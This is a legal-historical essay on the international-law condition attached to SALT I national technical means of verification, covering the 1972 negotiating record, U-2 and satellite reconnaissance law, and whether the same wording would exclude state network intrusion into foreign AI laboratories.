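# The international-law condition on SALT national technical means: what it excluded, and whether it would exclude network intrusion into AI laboratories

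## What the 1972 verification clause says

National technical means of verification (NTM) are the technical systems for collecting intelligence, chiefly satellites, that a state itself operates to check whether another state is complying with a treaty. The rule that protects them dates from 26 May 1972, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The ABM Treaty, or *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), restricted defences against long-range missiles. The *SALT I* Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years.

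Neither agreement gave inspectors access to the other side's territory. Each party would watch the other with its own equipment, and each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment as long as the other used it "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law", a condition that neither agreement explains.

Negotiators who want to limit AI development could reuse the same words, because a government that doubts a rival's promises has few ways to see inside a foreign AI laboratory. One is network intrusion, meaning a state's unauthorised access to computers in another state. Whether the condition would allow it depends first on how the 1972 text works.

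### Watching from outside

The Soviet Union had long resisted opening its territory to foreign observation. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, a plan for each side to allow the other to fly monitored reconnaissance flights over its territory. Moscow dismissed it as "legalized espionage", according to a paper in the CIA's declassified files. American planners therefore intensively researched ways to verify an agreement "without requiring access to the territory of the other side", according to a State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. *Verification*, a 1985 study by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, judged inspection much less useful than many in the West assumed, for both political and technical reasons.

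Two events in 1960 shaped what "watching from outside" would mean. In May a Soviet missile brought down a U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, deep inside the Soviet Union. In August the United States flew its first successful photographic satellite mission, under the CORONA programme. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history based on declassified documents, the early satellites circled the Earth for about a day, then dropped their film in a capsule, and analysts in Washington might wait several more days to see it. The pictures showed buildings, submarines and aircraft without much detail. From 1963 a second satellite, GAMBIT, added close-up photographs of about U-2 quality.

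By 1968 American analysts were willing to state flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year. They reasoned that CORONA satellites would have photographed any that existed. The Space Review suggests that this confidence in satellites helped the American government contemplate a treaty without inspectors, although few records of the high-level debate are open.

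The U-2 and the satellite did much the same job, but different law applied to them. A state owns the airspace above it, so a foreign aircraft needs permission to enter. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, states this principle for its members. The Soviet Union was not a member in 1960 but relied on the same principle. *Some Legal Implications of the U-2 and RB-47 Incidents* records that the Soviet complaint about the U-2 rested on the violation of the country's frontier and airspace. Satellites orbit in outer space, which no state owns. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, quoted in War on the Rocks, it is "not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty". The American case for satellites followed from this lack of ownership. *Surveillance from Space*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explains the case by analogy with a ship on the high seas, whose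 crew may look at a foreign coast without permission.

Espionage can fall on either side of this division, because the word means secretly obtaining what another state wants to keep secret, wherever the collector is. Photographing a missile silo could therefore count as trespass from a U-2 and as ordinary observation from a satellite, but as espionage in both cases to someone who cared more about the purpose than the place. Almost every state punishes spies under its own criminal law. No general treaty forbids states to spy on one another in peacetime, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law (the unwritten rules that grow out of state practice) does.

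### Article XII, paragraph by paragraph

Article XII of the ABM Treaty has three paragraphs. The first opens with a purpose, "providing assurance of compliance with the provisions of this Treaty", then provides that each party "shall use" the NTM at its disposal, and ends with the international-law condition. "Shall" is a slightly odd verb here, since neither government needed a treaty obligation to spy on the other. In practice, the wording recognized for the first time in a treaty between the two states that such collection had a legitimate use.

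The condition does not list approved or forbidden methods. Its content comes from general international law, so two governments could accept every word of the paragraph and still disagree about what it ruled out. The Department of State (1972), in its 10 June letter submitting the agreements to President Nixon, explained that the paragraph required no change in current operating practices for the systems that would serve as NTM. The letter shows how the US government understood the text, but it is weaker evidence of what the Soviet government had accepted, because the Soviet delegation had said a few months earlier that it saw no need for a statement on the subject.

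In paragraph 2, each party promises not to interfere with the other party's NTM "operating in accordance with paragraph 1 of this article". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, no earlier treaty had contained such a promise. The Department of State gave one example of what it covered, a satellite in orbit that verifies the treaty. The text does not define "interfere". Destroying a satellite must qualify, and blinding its camera very probably does. In *An Inference about Interference*, the lawyer David Koplow (2014) interpreted the word much more broadly, arguing that a state also breaks the promise if it tests an anti-satellite weapon against its own target, because the debris will sooner or later interfere with somebody's NTM.

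The reference back to paragraph 1 makes the condition part of the non-interference duty, so it limits both how the collecting state may operate and what the other state must tolerate. Suppose the United States had flown another U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1973 to look for missile-defence radars, and Soviet forces had shot it down. Washington could have truthfully replied that the aircraft was a national technical means and was verifying the treaty. But if the flight broke international law by entering Soviet airspace, it was not operating in accordance with paragraph 1, so the Soviet promise not to interfere did not cover it.

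The treaty appoints no judge to decide whether a given system meets the condition, so each government decided for itself, in the first instance, whether a foreign sensor overhead was lawful. Article XIII sets up a Standing Consultative Commission of representatives from the two governments to consider, among other things, questions of "unintended interference" with NTM. The Commission could discuss a dispute but had no power to impose a ruling. This arrangement was loose, given that the clause's key term has no definition, and it probably worked as well as it did because both sides had satellites to lose.

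In paragraph 3 each party undertakes not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by NTM. The paragraph exempts current practices of construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could continue to do so. The American delegation worried about borderline cases, and on 20 May 1972 it put on record the importance it attached to the matching article of the Interim Agreement, particularly as it applied to submarines being fitted out or at their berths.

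Paragraph 3 lacks the phrase about operating in accordance with paragraph 1. Read literally, it would forbid a state to hide a launcher even from a collector who was breaking the law. A tarpaulin that only blocked the view of a trespassing aircraft would violate the treaty. It is hard to believe that either side meant this. The Department of State evidently did not read the paragraph that way. Its letter describes verification by NTM that operate in accordance with international law, and then a ban on interference with, or deliberate concealment from, "such means". On this reading, the international-law condition applies to all three paragraphs, though the drafters stated the link only in the second.

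Article V of the Interim Agreement repeats the three paragraphs, changing only the name of the instrument. The agreement expired in 1977, according to Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, who valued the clause mainly as legal cover for monitoring satellites. The ABM Treaty lasted until the American withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. By then several later treaties had adopted the clause, some with changes.

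### Two filters

Paragraph 2 protects a method of collection only if it is a national technical means and the state uses it lawfully. People who discuss the clause often treat these two requirements as one, which makes it hard to tell what they think the lawfulness requirement excluded.

Gleason and Riesbeck (2020), writing for the Aerospace Corporation's space policy centre, report that neither the arms control treaties nor their negotiating records define NTM, and that both governments preferred to leave the term undefined. A definition would have exposed sources and methods and revealed which kinds of cheating would go undetected. It might also have excluded sensors that nobody had invented yet.

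The words still have some content. "National" points to a state's own systems rather than an international inspectorate. "Technical" points to equipment and, on any ordinary reading, excludes human agents. If an agent counted as a technical means because he used a miniature camera, so would almost every spy since the invention of photography, and the word "technical" would add nothing.

There is also good evidence that the term covered more than satellites. The two sides agreed not to deploy phased-array radars (which steer their beams electronically) above a certain power, since these could become the base of a missile defence. According to the Department of State, they exempted radars that track objects in space or serve as NTM. A ground radar could therefore be NTM by the parties' own agreement. Gleason and Riesbeck also include sensors on aircraft and under water. The United States was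 already collecting the signals that Soviet missiles sent during test flights, using ground stations around the Soviet periphery, ships, and aircraft that operated beneath the missiles' paths.

The other filter concerns how equipment is used, so the same equipment can pass in one case and fail in another. An aircraft that records missile signals from above the high seas has not entered any country's territory. If it crosses the coast without permission, it is still a national technical means, but it now has a legal problem. The NTM label alone therefore does little to establish whether a use is lawful, since it fits the U-2 aircraft as well as the CORONA satellites.

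Human agents are not NTM, so the international-law condition in paragraph 1 of Article XII does not apply to them. The article neither protects nor forbids their use. Network intrusion is harder to classify, because the software is plainly technical but runs on a computer that belongs to someone else.

### Protected, merely lawful, unlawful

The two filters produce three possible outcomes for a method of collection. It can be protected by the treaty, lawful without protection, or unlawful.

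A state must not interfere with another state's protected methods. The standard example is a satellite photographing a missile-defence site near Moscow, which is protected at least if one accepts the American view that observation from orbit is lawful.

A method of collection can be lawful under international law without being protected by Article XII. An embassy officer who reads Soviet engineering journals breaks no international law, but reading journals is not NTM, so Moscow could stop publishing them without violating the treaty. The target of such collection may frustrate it by any lawful means. The requirement that the means be lawful can matter a good deal. For example, a satellite outside Article XII would still be covered by the Outer Space Treaty, which obliges states to act with "due regard" for one another's interests in space. Gleason and Riesbeck consider that obligation much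 less explicit than the ban on interfering with NTM, but they note that many scholars think deliberate interference with a satellite would violate it.

An unlawful collection method breaches international law whether or not any arms control treaty exists, and the injured state can protest and demand that the collection stop. If the collecting state uses the method as a national technical means of verification, it also breaks its promise in paragraph 1 to use such means lawfully.

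A method of collection can lack protection under Article XII without being unlawful, though the two are commonly confused. A method is unprotected if it fails any one of the conditions for protection, and the text of Article XII may be enough to show that it does. Showing that a method is unlawful requires identifying a rule of international law that forbids it. Legality alone doesn't confer protection either, so a government might concede that a certain kind of collection is legal and still feel free to jam it.

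### Only this treaty's provisions

The opening words of paragraph 1 also limit protection to NTM that provide assurance of compliance with "this Treaty". The ABM Treaty therefore protected collection on missile defences, and the Interim Agreement protected collection on the launchers and submarines it limited. Neither protected a search for bomber bases or tank factories, because neither agreement regulated them.

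The limit is clear in the text, but it was close to meaningless for reconnaissance satellites. Such a satellite photographs missile silos and tank factories on the same pass and the same roll of film, so nobody could interfere with its other spying without also interfering with verification. In May 1969 the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, proposed separating the two jobs with an openly acknowledged satellite used only to verify a treaty. This would also have spared both governments from revealing anything about their secret programmes. The administration did not take up the proposal.

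Major Harold Coyle followed the talks for the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency in charge of American spy satellites. In October 1972 he wrote, in correspondence quoted by The Space Review, that collection would mainly follow threats to the United States, "whether covered by treaty or not". Gleason and Riesbeck conclude that over time the two governments extended the ban on interference until in effect it covered all of each other's national security satellites. This restraint went further than the wording of Article XII required.

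Gleason and Riesbeck cite a member of the Soviet Academy's Institute of State and Law who argued in 1979 that satellite overflight becomes unlawful when it gathers intelligence for purposes other than monitoring the treaty. The text of Article XII supports part of this argument, since it does not protect collection for other purposes. But it does not make such collection unlawful, so that claim would need to rest on another rule of law.

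## How the condition was agreed in 1972 without being defined

The two governments never wrote down which rules of international law they had in mind when they agreed on the condition. American officials noticed the omission before the signing, drafted a sentence to address it, and argued over whether to use it. In March 1972 President Nixon told his negotiators to leave the sentence out. Most of the evidence about what the parties intended comes from American papers on that argument and a few second-hand reports of what Soviet negotiators said.

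### Talking about satellites

Part of the wording is older than SALT. Robert Perry, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, wrote in *The Faces of Verification* (1977) that negotiators on a nuclear test ban were already using the phrase "existing means of detection" in 1961, and that the word "technical" came from the Soviet side. He dated the full phrase "national technical means" to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, but this appears to be a mistake, because that treaty has no verification clause. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* dates the phrase's first use in a treaty to 1972.

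In 1968 American officials began to settle what their delegates could say about satellites. The Department of the Air Force's *Impact of SALT Ratification on NRP*, an undated set of talking notes on the satellite reconnaissance programme, records the sequence. In September 1968 the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) proposed letting delegates use the term "information-gathering satellites" when they discussed "national means of verification". A week later the committee on satellite reconnaissance policy concluded that the agreement itself would not mention them explicitly. On 14 May 1969, under Nixon, a steering committee approved a paper that let delegates tell Soviet negotiators that national means included information-gathering satellites, but not how effective those satellites were.

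The steering committee considered satellites the only feasible way to monitor a limit on strategic arms, and it wanted to avoid a confrontation over them. In July the Director of Central Intelligence added stricter guidance, which told delegates to let the Soviet side lead any discussion of Soviet weapons and to avoid naming any specific intelligence source or method, however innocuous it seemed. They could refer to American intelligence only when they were confident the Soviets already knew the United States had it, for example from photographs of weapons on parade. The Director reaffirmed this guidance in April 1970, and it held for the rest of the talks.

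These rules left very little room to discuss which methods were lawful. The two governments couldn't do that without naming the methods, and the American delegates had permission to name only one. They could say that national means "includes" satellites, but not what else it included.

### The U-2 exchange of 1970

Until 1970 the United States officially demanded on-site inspection, and the Soviet Union usually refused, calling it an excuse for espionage. That year, according to Perry, Moscow unambiguously rejected any further discussion of inspection. Soviet negotiators also made plain that they would distinguish permissible national means from espionage. They offered no formal definition, but said informally that the U-2 flights were an example of espionage.

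Perry added that nobody established why the Soviets considered the flights espionage. They might have objected to the aircraft flying through the atmosphere above Soviet territory, in which case a satellite would be acceptable whatever camera it carried. But if they objected to the detail in the photographs, each improvement in satellite cameras would bring satellites closer to espionage.

Perry thought Moscow might have tolerated the American systems of 1970–1972 because it considered them inferior in some respect to the U-2 of 1960. In photography they were not inferior, since GAMBIT had roughly matched the U-2 from 1963. In *Breakout*, a draft that RAND had prepared for ACDA by about 1976, William Harris put the resolution of the best American satellite photography at about half a foot. He asked at what resolution observation becomes espionage, and whether intent also counts. The 1970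 exchange had answered neither question.

The American delegation "did not inquire too closely", in Perry's words. This was probably prudent, because if the Soviet negotiators had replied that they objected to detail, the Americans would have had to either sign despite an explicit objection or argue about capabilities their instructions forbade them to reveal.

Perry's account is not strong evidence, though. He wrote it seven years later, cites only an unpublished paper of his own, and names no Soviet speaker. It also seems to conflict with a memorandum that Major Coyle of the National Reconnaissance Office wrote in March 1972, during the talks. Coyle recorded that the negotiators had not specifically discussed what national means comprised or what the generally recognized law was. Both men could be right if the U-2 remark was made in private and nobody followed it up in a formal session.

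A second record of informal talks in 1970 comes from the negotiating round that ended on 18 December, which included private discussions of verification. The Space Review quotes an American summary of these discussions. According to the summary, the Soviet side showed a "desire to protect their own satellite capability", and the Americans came away with an implied understanding that neither side would interfere with the other's national means or conceal things beyond its established construction practices. This understanding resembles paragraphs 2 and 3 of Article XII in outline, but the quoted summary does not mention international law.

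Interference was also the more pressing worry. The Soviet Union had tested anti-satellite weapons in October 1970. The French press reported that somebody had interfered with an American satellite. The National Reconnaissance Office had no reason to believe this, but after the reports appeared, NATO officials feared that SALT might produce no ban on interference.

Neither Perry nor Coyle identifies the government that proposed the condition. The circumstances weakly suggest that it was the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators wanted to distinguish verification from espionage, and a duty to obey international law gave them a way to do so. The Americans later tried to limit the effect of the words, which would be odd if they had proposed them. But the US government believed its satellites were lawful, so it might have offered the condition as a small concession to a Soviet concern.

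The formula was not new. In 1963 both governments had accepted a UN resolution under which states would explore and use space "in accordance with international law". Harris recalls that Soviet diplomats had first tried hard to add a ban on space espionage. They accepted the general wording but, in Harris's view, did not give up their claim that such espionage was illegal. Both governments therefore had some experience of accepting a reference to international law while disagreeing about the law.

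### The sentence Washington wanted on the record

The paragraph Coyle copied from the joint draft treaty in March 1972 matches the signed paragraph 1 word for word. Both delegations already had the condition's wording, so the late dispute was about what to put beside it.

Coyle set out the American plan on 16 March in the National Reconnaissance Office's *A Relevant Issue for SALT VII, Helsinki* (1972). The delegation would place an interpretive statement on the negotiating record to fix what the treaty's words meant. One of its two sentences repeated the obligation in paragraph 1 after the words "It is agreed". The other added that this obligation "will not require changes from current operating practices and procedures" in the use of national technical means.

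Only the American side would make the statement, although its opening words suggested otherwise. The plan depended on the Soviet delegation remaining silent, as it had agreed to do at working level. That silence would have been useful to the Americans because, when a government hears such a statement before signing and does not object, the other side can later argue that it accepted the interpretation.

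The statement named no system, so whatever the United States was doing in 1972 would have counted as consistent with international law, whether or not Moscow knew about it. It would not have covered U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, because the United States had sent none since 1960. But Harris quotes a passage on press leaks that mentions American submarines that had entered Soviet territorial waters to monitor weapons tests. A Soviet lawyer had good reason to be wary of the statement, because if such missions were among the "current practices" of 1972 and counted as national technical means, Soviet silence would have meant accepting collection from inside the Soviet Union's own waters as lawful.

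On 2 February 1972 the Soviet delegation changed its position and would now respond if the Americans introduced the statement. According to Coyle's paraphrase, the Soviets would reply that Article XII was adequate as it stood, that each side should use its national means consistently with international law, and that paragraph 1 needed no clarification if the American use was legal.

The answer was clever because it would have let the Soviet delegation accept international law as the test without saying whether American satellites passed it. The exchange would also have left Washington worse off than if it had said nothing, because the record would have contained an American claim of legality followed by a conditional Soviet reply.

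The reversal came two days before the Vienna round closed, during a wider dispute in Washington about interpretations. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt (1972), in *SALT -- Verification Panel Meeting, 9 February*, described that dispute to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Some agencies, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, wanted both delegations to initial each interpretation. Others apparently thought a plenary statement was enough. The two officials recommended a review of the draft language and its interpretations. ACDA doubted that a review was needed, since other agencies might use it to reopen old arguments.

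According to Coyle, the agencies had split three ways over the verification statement by mid-March. The Joint Chiefs wanted an agreed statement that current practices were legal, but would accept a unilateral one if the Soviet side stayed silent. The Defense Secretary's office wanted a formal statement for the record that current practices were legal. ACDA, the State Department and the CIA wanted no formal statement on legality, and asked that any statement the delegation made apply to both agreements.

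Coyle did not give their reasons, but each course had fairly clear drawbacks. The Joint Chiefs were asking for something that the Soviet delegation had just refused. The Defense Secretary's office wanted a statement that the United States could have made at any time, but a unilateral statement does not bind the side that rejects it. James Schlesinger, a later Secretary of Defense, conceded this point when a senator accused Moscow of violating an understanding on missiles. Perry quotes him as unsure "what binding force" an American interpretation of an American statement had on the Soviets.

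Saying nothing also carried a risk. Coyle reported speculation that, without a statement, the Soviet Union could later challenge satellites "or third country ground stations". These stations were American listening posts hosted by other countries, so they involved no entry into Soviet territory. Yet SIPRI's study found that Moscow never accepted them as legitimate national technical means. Americans who had taken part in arms control negotiations usually explained that the term was left undefined because Moscow would not explicitly recognize intelligence bases in third countries and Washington would not accept a definition that failed to cover them.

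### Nixon drops the statement

The decision came a week after Coyle's memorandum. Haig (1972) sent the agencies National Security Decision Memorandum 158, *Instructions for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks at Helsinki (SALT VII)*, dated 23 March, in which Nixon set the American position for the final round. In item 3j of Annex A, which covers the interpretive statement on verification for both agreements, Nixon instructed the delegation not to make "the proposed statement on operation of national means of verification", without giving a reason.

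Nixon was willing to use interpretive statements on other subjects. In the same annex he told the delegation to seek Soviet agreement to the American interpretation on missile-defence interceptors with several warheads. He also wanted the two heads of delegation, or people they chose, to initial a summary of agreed interpretations that both governments could use in public. On verification he chose to say nothing, as ACDA, the State Department and the CIA had recommended.

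The plan for a public summary may help to explain the choice. The US government still did not officially admit that it photographed the Soviet Union from space, and a published sentence defending "current operating practices" would have led people to ask what those practices were. The Soviet delegation's promise to reply was probably the stronger reason, because it meant the statement could no longer produce the unopposed record that had made it attractive.

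The sentence's assurance about current operating practices reappeared, nearly unchanged, in the State Department's letter of 10 June, which went to Congress with the agreements. Congress thus received an interpretation that Nixon had told the delegation not to put to the Soviet side, and the administration already knew that Moscow would have responded to the same words.

A few days before that letter, senior officials met to decide how much to disclose. The State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting* record General Royal Allison, who represented the Joint Chiefs, saying that a reference to satellites was "originally in the text" and was removed to avoid publicity. He probably meant a draft of the material for Congress rather than a draft of Article XII. He had just been speaking of "the release", and he said that the Chiefs did not want the reference "back in", which would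 be an odd thing to say about a treaty that both leaders had already signed.

Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, said at the same meeting that the agreements rested on many understandings the delegations had reached in small private meetings, "but that doesn't make them part of the agreements". On Smith's view, an informal Soviet remark that the U-2 was an instrument of espionage would not be part of the ABM Treaty, even if every American present had agreed with it.

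### Construction practices, but not collection practices

Under paragraph 3 of Article XII, the duty "shall not require changes" in current construction practices. The Americans had given up nearly the same wording for collection. The two sentences are so similar that the drafters of one probably had the other in front of them.

The treaty therefore lets the parties keep their existing ways of building weapons, but paragraph 1 has no express exemption for their existing ways of monitoring them. A party could defend a roof over a shipyard as an existing practice, but it would have to show that international law allowed it to photograph a shipyard by satellite.

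The absence of express protection for the collection practices of 1972 does not show that the parties meant to end them, and both governments went on flying satellites. Paragraph 1 also provides that each party "shall use" the means "at its disposal", which both governments knew were chiefly satellites. If satellite photography were unlawful as such, the paragraph would require each party to verify the treaty while denying it the main tool for doing so. A reader should avoid an interpretation that defeats the clause, so the text supports the legality of at least some satellite observation in 1972. It leaves open how much detail a party could collect and what other systems it could use.

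### The case for the open reading

The open reading is the view that the parties never defined what the condition excluded, so there was nothing in particular that both had agreed to rule out. The best evidence for it is Coyle's memorandum, because he wrote it before the signing and had no theory of the treaty to defend. He explained to his own office that the Americans wanted a statement because nobody at the talks had discussed what the law was.

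SIPRI's study points out that the agreed statements and treaties of the period define missile-defence radars and "new types" of missile in great detail, but none of them defines national technical means. Since the two delegations were willing to argue over the diameter of a missile silo, they must have left the central term of the verification article undefined on purpose. Vagueness suited them, not least because it spared them a long argument over limits.

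The events of February and March 1972 strengthen the case for the open reading. By then both sides knew that the legality of current practices was in question. The Americans had drafted an answer, and the Soviet delegation had declined to endorse it. Washington then signed the unchanged text, although its own officials had warned that silence might allow a later challenge. An advocate of the open reading can argue that the two governments left the question unsettled on purpose, because each preferred that to the answer the other might give.

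If this is right, the 1972 record does not settle what the condition excluded. A government could not cite it to exclude network intrusion from an AI agreement on the ground that the condition had always excluded secret entry, or to permit intrusion on the ground that the superpowers had approved every technical method in use. Either argument would have to rest on current international law, and copying the 1972 wording alone would leave the disagreement unresolved.

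One objection is that a clause can refer to outside rules without anyone discussing them. A builder who promises to work "in accordance with local regulations" has promised to obey the fire code even if he has never read it, and the parties to the ABM Treaty could likewise have bound themselves to whatever international law required. This objection is good where the law was settled, but much weaker where the two governments disputed the law, as they did over espionage from space. The open reading is therefore most convincing for satellites and weaker for aircraft, because the American case for satellites had never depended on a right to fly through another country's airspace.

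### One government's papers

The other weakness of the open reading is that its sources are all internal American documents. Washington kept Coyle's memorandum, the agency positions and Nixon's instructions secret for decades. When a treaty's text is unclear, lawyers turn to the record of the negotiation, meaning what the parties said and showed to each other. Documents that one government kept to itself are not part of that record. These can prove that American officials regarded the condition as undefined, but not that Soviet officials did.

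The Soviet reply of 2 February was at least meant for the Americans. The Soviet delegation could have called Article XII adequate as it stood either to keep the question open or because it thought the answer obvious. If Soviet lawyers believed, as some had written since 1960, that espionage was unlawful from any height, then the words "consistent with international law" already protected their position. They would have seen no reason to clarify the paragraph and good reason to stop the Americans from doing so.

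Harris favoured something like this second explanation. He argued that Moscow had never accepted a right to spy from space, and that it had kept a legal argument ready in case it ever wanted to disable American satellites. He therefore described the treaty's protection of NTM as vulnerable to Soviet reinterpretation of international law. His paper was a preliminary draft that had not gone through RAND's usual review, and he wrote it to warn about weaknesses, so it may overstate how deliberate the Soviet position was.

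Harris also cites contrary evidence from a Soviet author. In September 1974 G. A. Trofimenko wrote, in the journal of the Soviet institute for the study of the United States, that the SALT agreements meant verification "primarily by satellite, but also by other technical observation systems". This published Soviet statement goes further than the treaty text by identifying satellites as national technical means. But it is weak evidence about the condition, because Trofimenko named only the equipment. A government could agree that satellites were the right equipment while maintaining that some uses of them were espionage.

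The U-2 is the only case on which the record shows the two sides close to a shared position. Soviet negotiators called the flights espionage, and their objection excluded the U-2 whether it was to the route or to the photographs. The Americans had stopped the flights ten years earlier and asked for no right to resume them. The State Department later described national means as systems that operate outside the other side's territory. Perhaps nobody discussed aircraft in 1972 because the two sides no longer disagreed about them.

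## The view that it excluded whatever entered the other state's territory

Before SALT began, the State Department described national means of verification as surveillance from "outside the territory or territorial waters of the other side". On the territorial reading, the condition had much the same meaning and excluded only collection that entered the other state's land, waters or airspace without consent. A satellite passes that test and a spy plane over the other country fails it, regardless of how detailed their pictures are.

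The State Department, however, was describing the equipment, not the condition. If the treaty had used its wording, a U-2 over the Soviet Union would not have counted as a national technical means. Article XII does not specify where such means must operate, so a territorial limit has to come from the international law that paragraph 1 refers to. An advocate of this reading therefore needs to show that legality in 1972 depended on where the collector was, and that both governments accepted this.

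The wording of the condition gives this view some support. Paragraph 1 refers to "generally recognized principles" of international law, which is narrower than international law as a whole. By 1972 nearly every government agreed that a foreign aircraft needs permission to enter a country's airspace, so that principle was generally recognized. There was no such agreement that spying itself was unlawful. Chesterman (2006), in *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold War*, describes two camps of lawyers. One holds that peacetime spying is unlawful however often states do it, and the other that long tolerance has made it lawful within limits. The support from the wording is limited, because the phrase was common in diplomacy and there is no sign that either delegation chose it for its narrower meaning.

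### The border overhead

Before the First World War, lawyers argued over whether the air above a country was free, like the high seas, or belonged to the state below. The war convinced governments that they needed to control their airspace for military reasons. *Peacetime Reconnaissance from Air Space and Outer Space* (Fedele, 1965) traces the modern rule to the Paris Convention of 1919, which recognized each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the air above its territory. Article 1 of the Chicago Convention repeats the principle. The Soviet Union made almost the same claim in its 1935 Air Code, and it joined the Chicago Convention in November 1970, a year and a half before it signed the ABM Treaty.

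Article 3 of that convention, as Wright (1960) quotes it in *Legal Aspects of the U-2 Incident*, forbids a state's military, customs and police aircraft to fly over another state "without authorization by special agreement or otherwise". Article 36 lets each state prohibit or regulate cameras on aircraft above its territory. Air law therefore regulated photography only from inside the airspace of the state that objected to it.

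By contrast, the Outer Space Treaty, which bound both governments from 1967, makes outer space free for all states to explore and use (Article I) and bars them from claiming sovereignty over any of it (Article II). A state therefore cannot invoke airspace rights against a satellite passing overhead, and the satellite's operator does not need its permission. Article III adds that states must conduct their activities in space in accordance with international law, so freedom of space would not make the use of a satellite lawful if it broke some other rule. Soviet lawyers thought there was such a rule against espionage, but an advocate of the territorial reading would reply that it was not generally recognized.

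Neither treaty says where airspace stops. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen, whom Fedele quotes, pictured a state's territory as a cone with its point at the centre of the Earth. If the cone had no upper end, every satellite would trespass on dozens of countries a day. Like American writers, Soviet writers did not want that result, since their country had launched the first satellite. According to *Some Legal Implications of the U-2 and RB-47 Incidents*, Soviet writers agreed almost unanimously after 1957 that sovereignty has, or should have, an upper limit, but none proposed a specific boundary.

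In practice, governments did not need to agree on exactly where airspace ended to agree on which side of that boundary every reconnaissance system of 1972 belonged. Hardly anything except rockets flew in the wide gap between the highest aircraft and the lowest satellites. By the early 1960s many American spacecraft had passed over the Soviet Union at heights of more than 100 miles, and Moscow had not objected to their passage. Soviet officials did protest privately in 1961 and early 1962, according to the National Reconnaissance Office, but they were objecting to the use of satellites for reconnaissance.

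### A U-2 and a GAMBIT over the same silo

The U-2 that Francis Gary Powers flew on 1 May 1960 was permanently based in Turkey. Wright writes that it took off from Pakistan and that Powers meant to cross the Soviet Union and land in Norway. He parachuted down near Sverdlovsk, in the Urals. According to the Soviet account, a missile had hit the aircraft at 60,000 to 68,000 feet (about 11 to 13 miles).

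The first GAMBIT satellite matched the U-2's photographs three years later, but it had to fly several times as high as the U-2, because a satellite in a much lower orbit soon falls back to Earth. According to The Space Review, it carried engines to adjust its orbit, partly to offset drag from the thin atmosphere at that height.

If both cameras had photographed the same missile silo, the prints would have shown about the same detail, and the Soviet government would have lost about the same secret. But the U-2, unlike GAMBIT, needed Soviet permission to be where it was. On the territorial reading, only that difference determines whether the condition excluded each camera. Later improvements in satellite cameras therefore did not change their legal position, and a state could rely on the rule for decades without renegotiating it as the technology improved.

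The Soviet Union may not have seen it that way, since Perry was unsure whether it objected to the U-2's overflight or to the detail. The American reaction in 1960 is easier to interpret. Washington did not protest when the Soviet Union shot down the aircraft, or when a Soviet court convicted Powers of espionage and sentenced him to ten years. At the UN Security Council, the American representative spoke of Soviet secrecy, the danger of surprise attack and the many Soviet spies in the West, but he did not claim a legal right to fly over the Soviet Union. Powers did not use the available defence that nobody knew how high Soviet sovereignty extended.

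In October 1960 John F. Kennedy, then a candidate for president, said that the U-2 flights "were not in accordance with international law". Three months later, as president, he announced that he had ordered the flights not to resume, and described them as "penetrating the air space of the Soviet Union". The condition in the ABM Treaty uses nearly the same words as his 1960 statement. American officials who agreed to the condition in 1972 could have known from Kennedy's statements that it excluded at least such flights.

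Other governments took a similar view. *Some Legal Implications* counts at least seven of the eleven members of the Security Council, including the two superpowers, as recognizing that Soviet sovereignty reached the height of the U-2. Only China, France and Italy played the point down, by mentioning the satellites that already passed over everyone. The Council rejected, by seven votes to two, a Soviet draft resolution that called the flights "aggressive acts". A member could vote against that draft and still consider the flights unlawful, since a trespass is not necessarily an attack. The next day the Council passed, with no votes against, a resolution appealing to governments to respect each other's sovereignty and territorial integrity.

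The United States, however, photographed Cuba from the air during the missile crisis of October 1962 and continued to do so after the crisis ended, so it evidently did not think that every unauthorised flight over another country was unlawful. Fedele, a lawyer in the US Air Force, wrote his study partly to examine the criticism that these flights violated Cuban sovereignty, and whether self-defence might justify them.

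But a government that pleads self-defence has accepted that it needs an excuse. Routine verification of a treaty that both sides appear to be keeping is far from an emergency, so the Cuban precedent would not have made ordinary U-2 flights over the Soviet Union lawful in 1973. It might have become relevant if the United States had suspected a sudden and dangerous violation. Neither the condition nor the territorial reading of it settles whether a state may rely on self-defence in that case.

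### The aircraft that stayed outside

On 1 July 1960, two months after Powers's flight, a Soviet fighter shot down a US Air Force RB-47, a reconnaissance version of a bomber, over the Barents Sea. The United States said the plane was making "electromagnetic observations", had never come within thirty miles of the Soviet coast, and was fifty miles out when the fighter attacked. The Soviet Union said it had entered Soviet airspace above territorial waters and ignored an order to land. The Soviets jailed the two survivors until January 1961.

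This time the United States protested loudly, demanded the crew's release and proposed sending the dispute to a fact-finding commission or the International Court of Justice. Nine members of the Security Council supported the proposal, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. The two missions had much the same purpose, so purpose cannot explain why the United States protested over the RB-47 but stayed silent about the U-2. Kennedy explained that only the U-2 had flown over Soviet territory.

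The Soviet case is more revealing, because Moscow had every reason to make the broadest complaint it could. If Soviet lawyers had thought spying was unlawful from anywhere, they could have relied on the aircraft's equipment alone, and its position would hardly have mattered. Instead, the two governments argued about where the aircraft had been. No state in the debate claimed a right to shoot down a foreign plane over the high seas, even a military plane close to the coast that might be on a reconnaissance mission. The British representative expressly defended such flights and said Soviet aircraft made them too.

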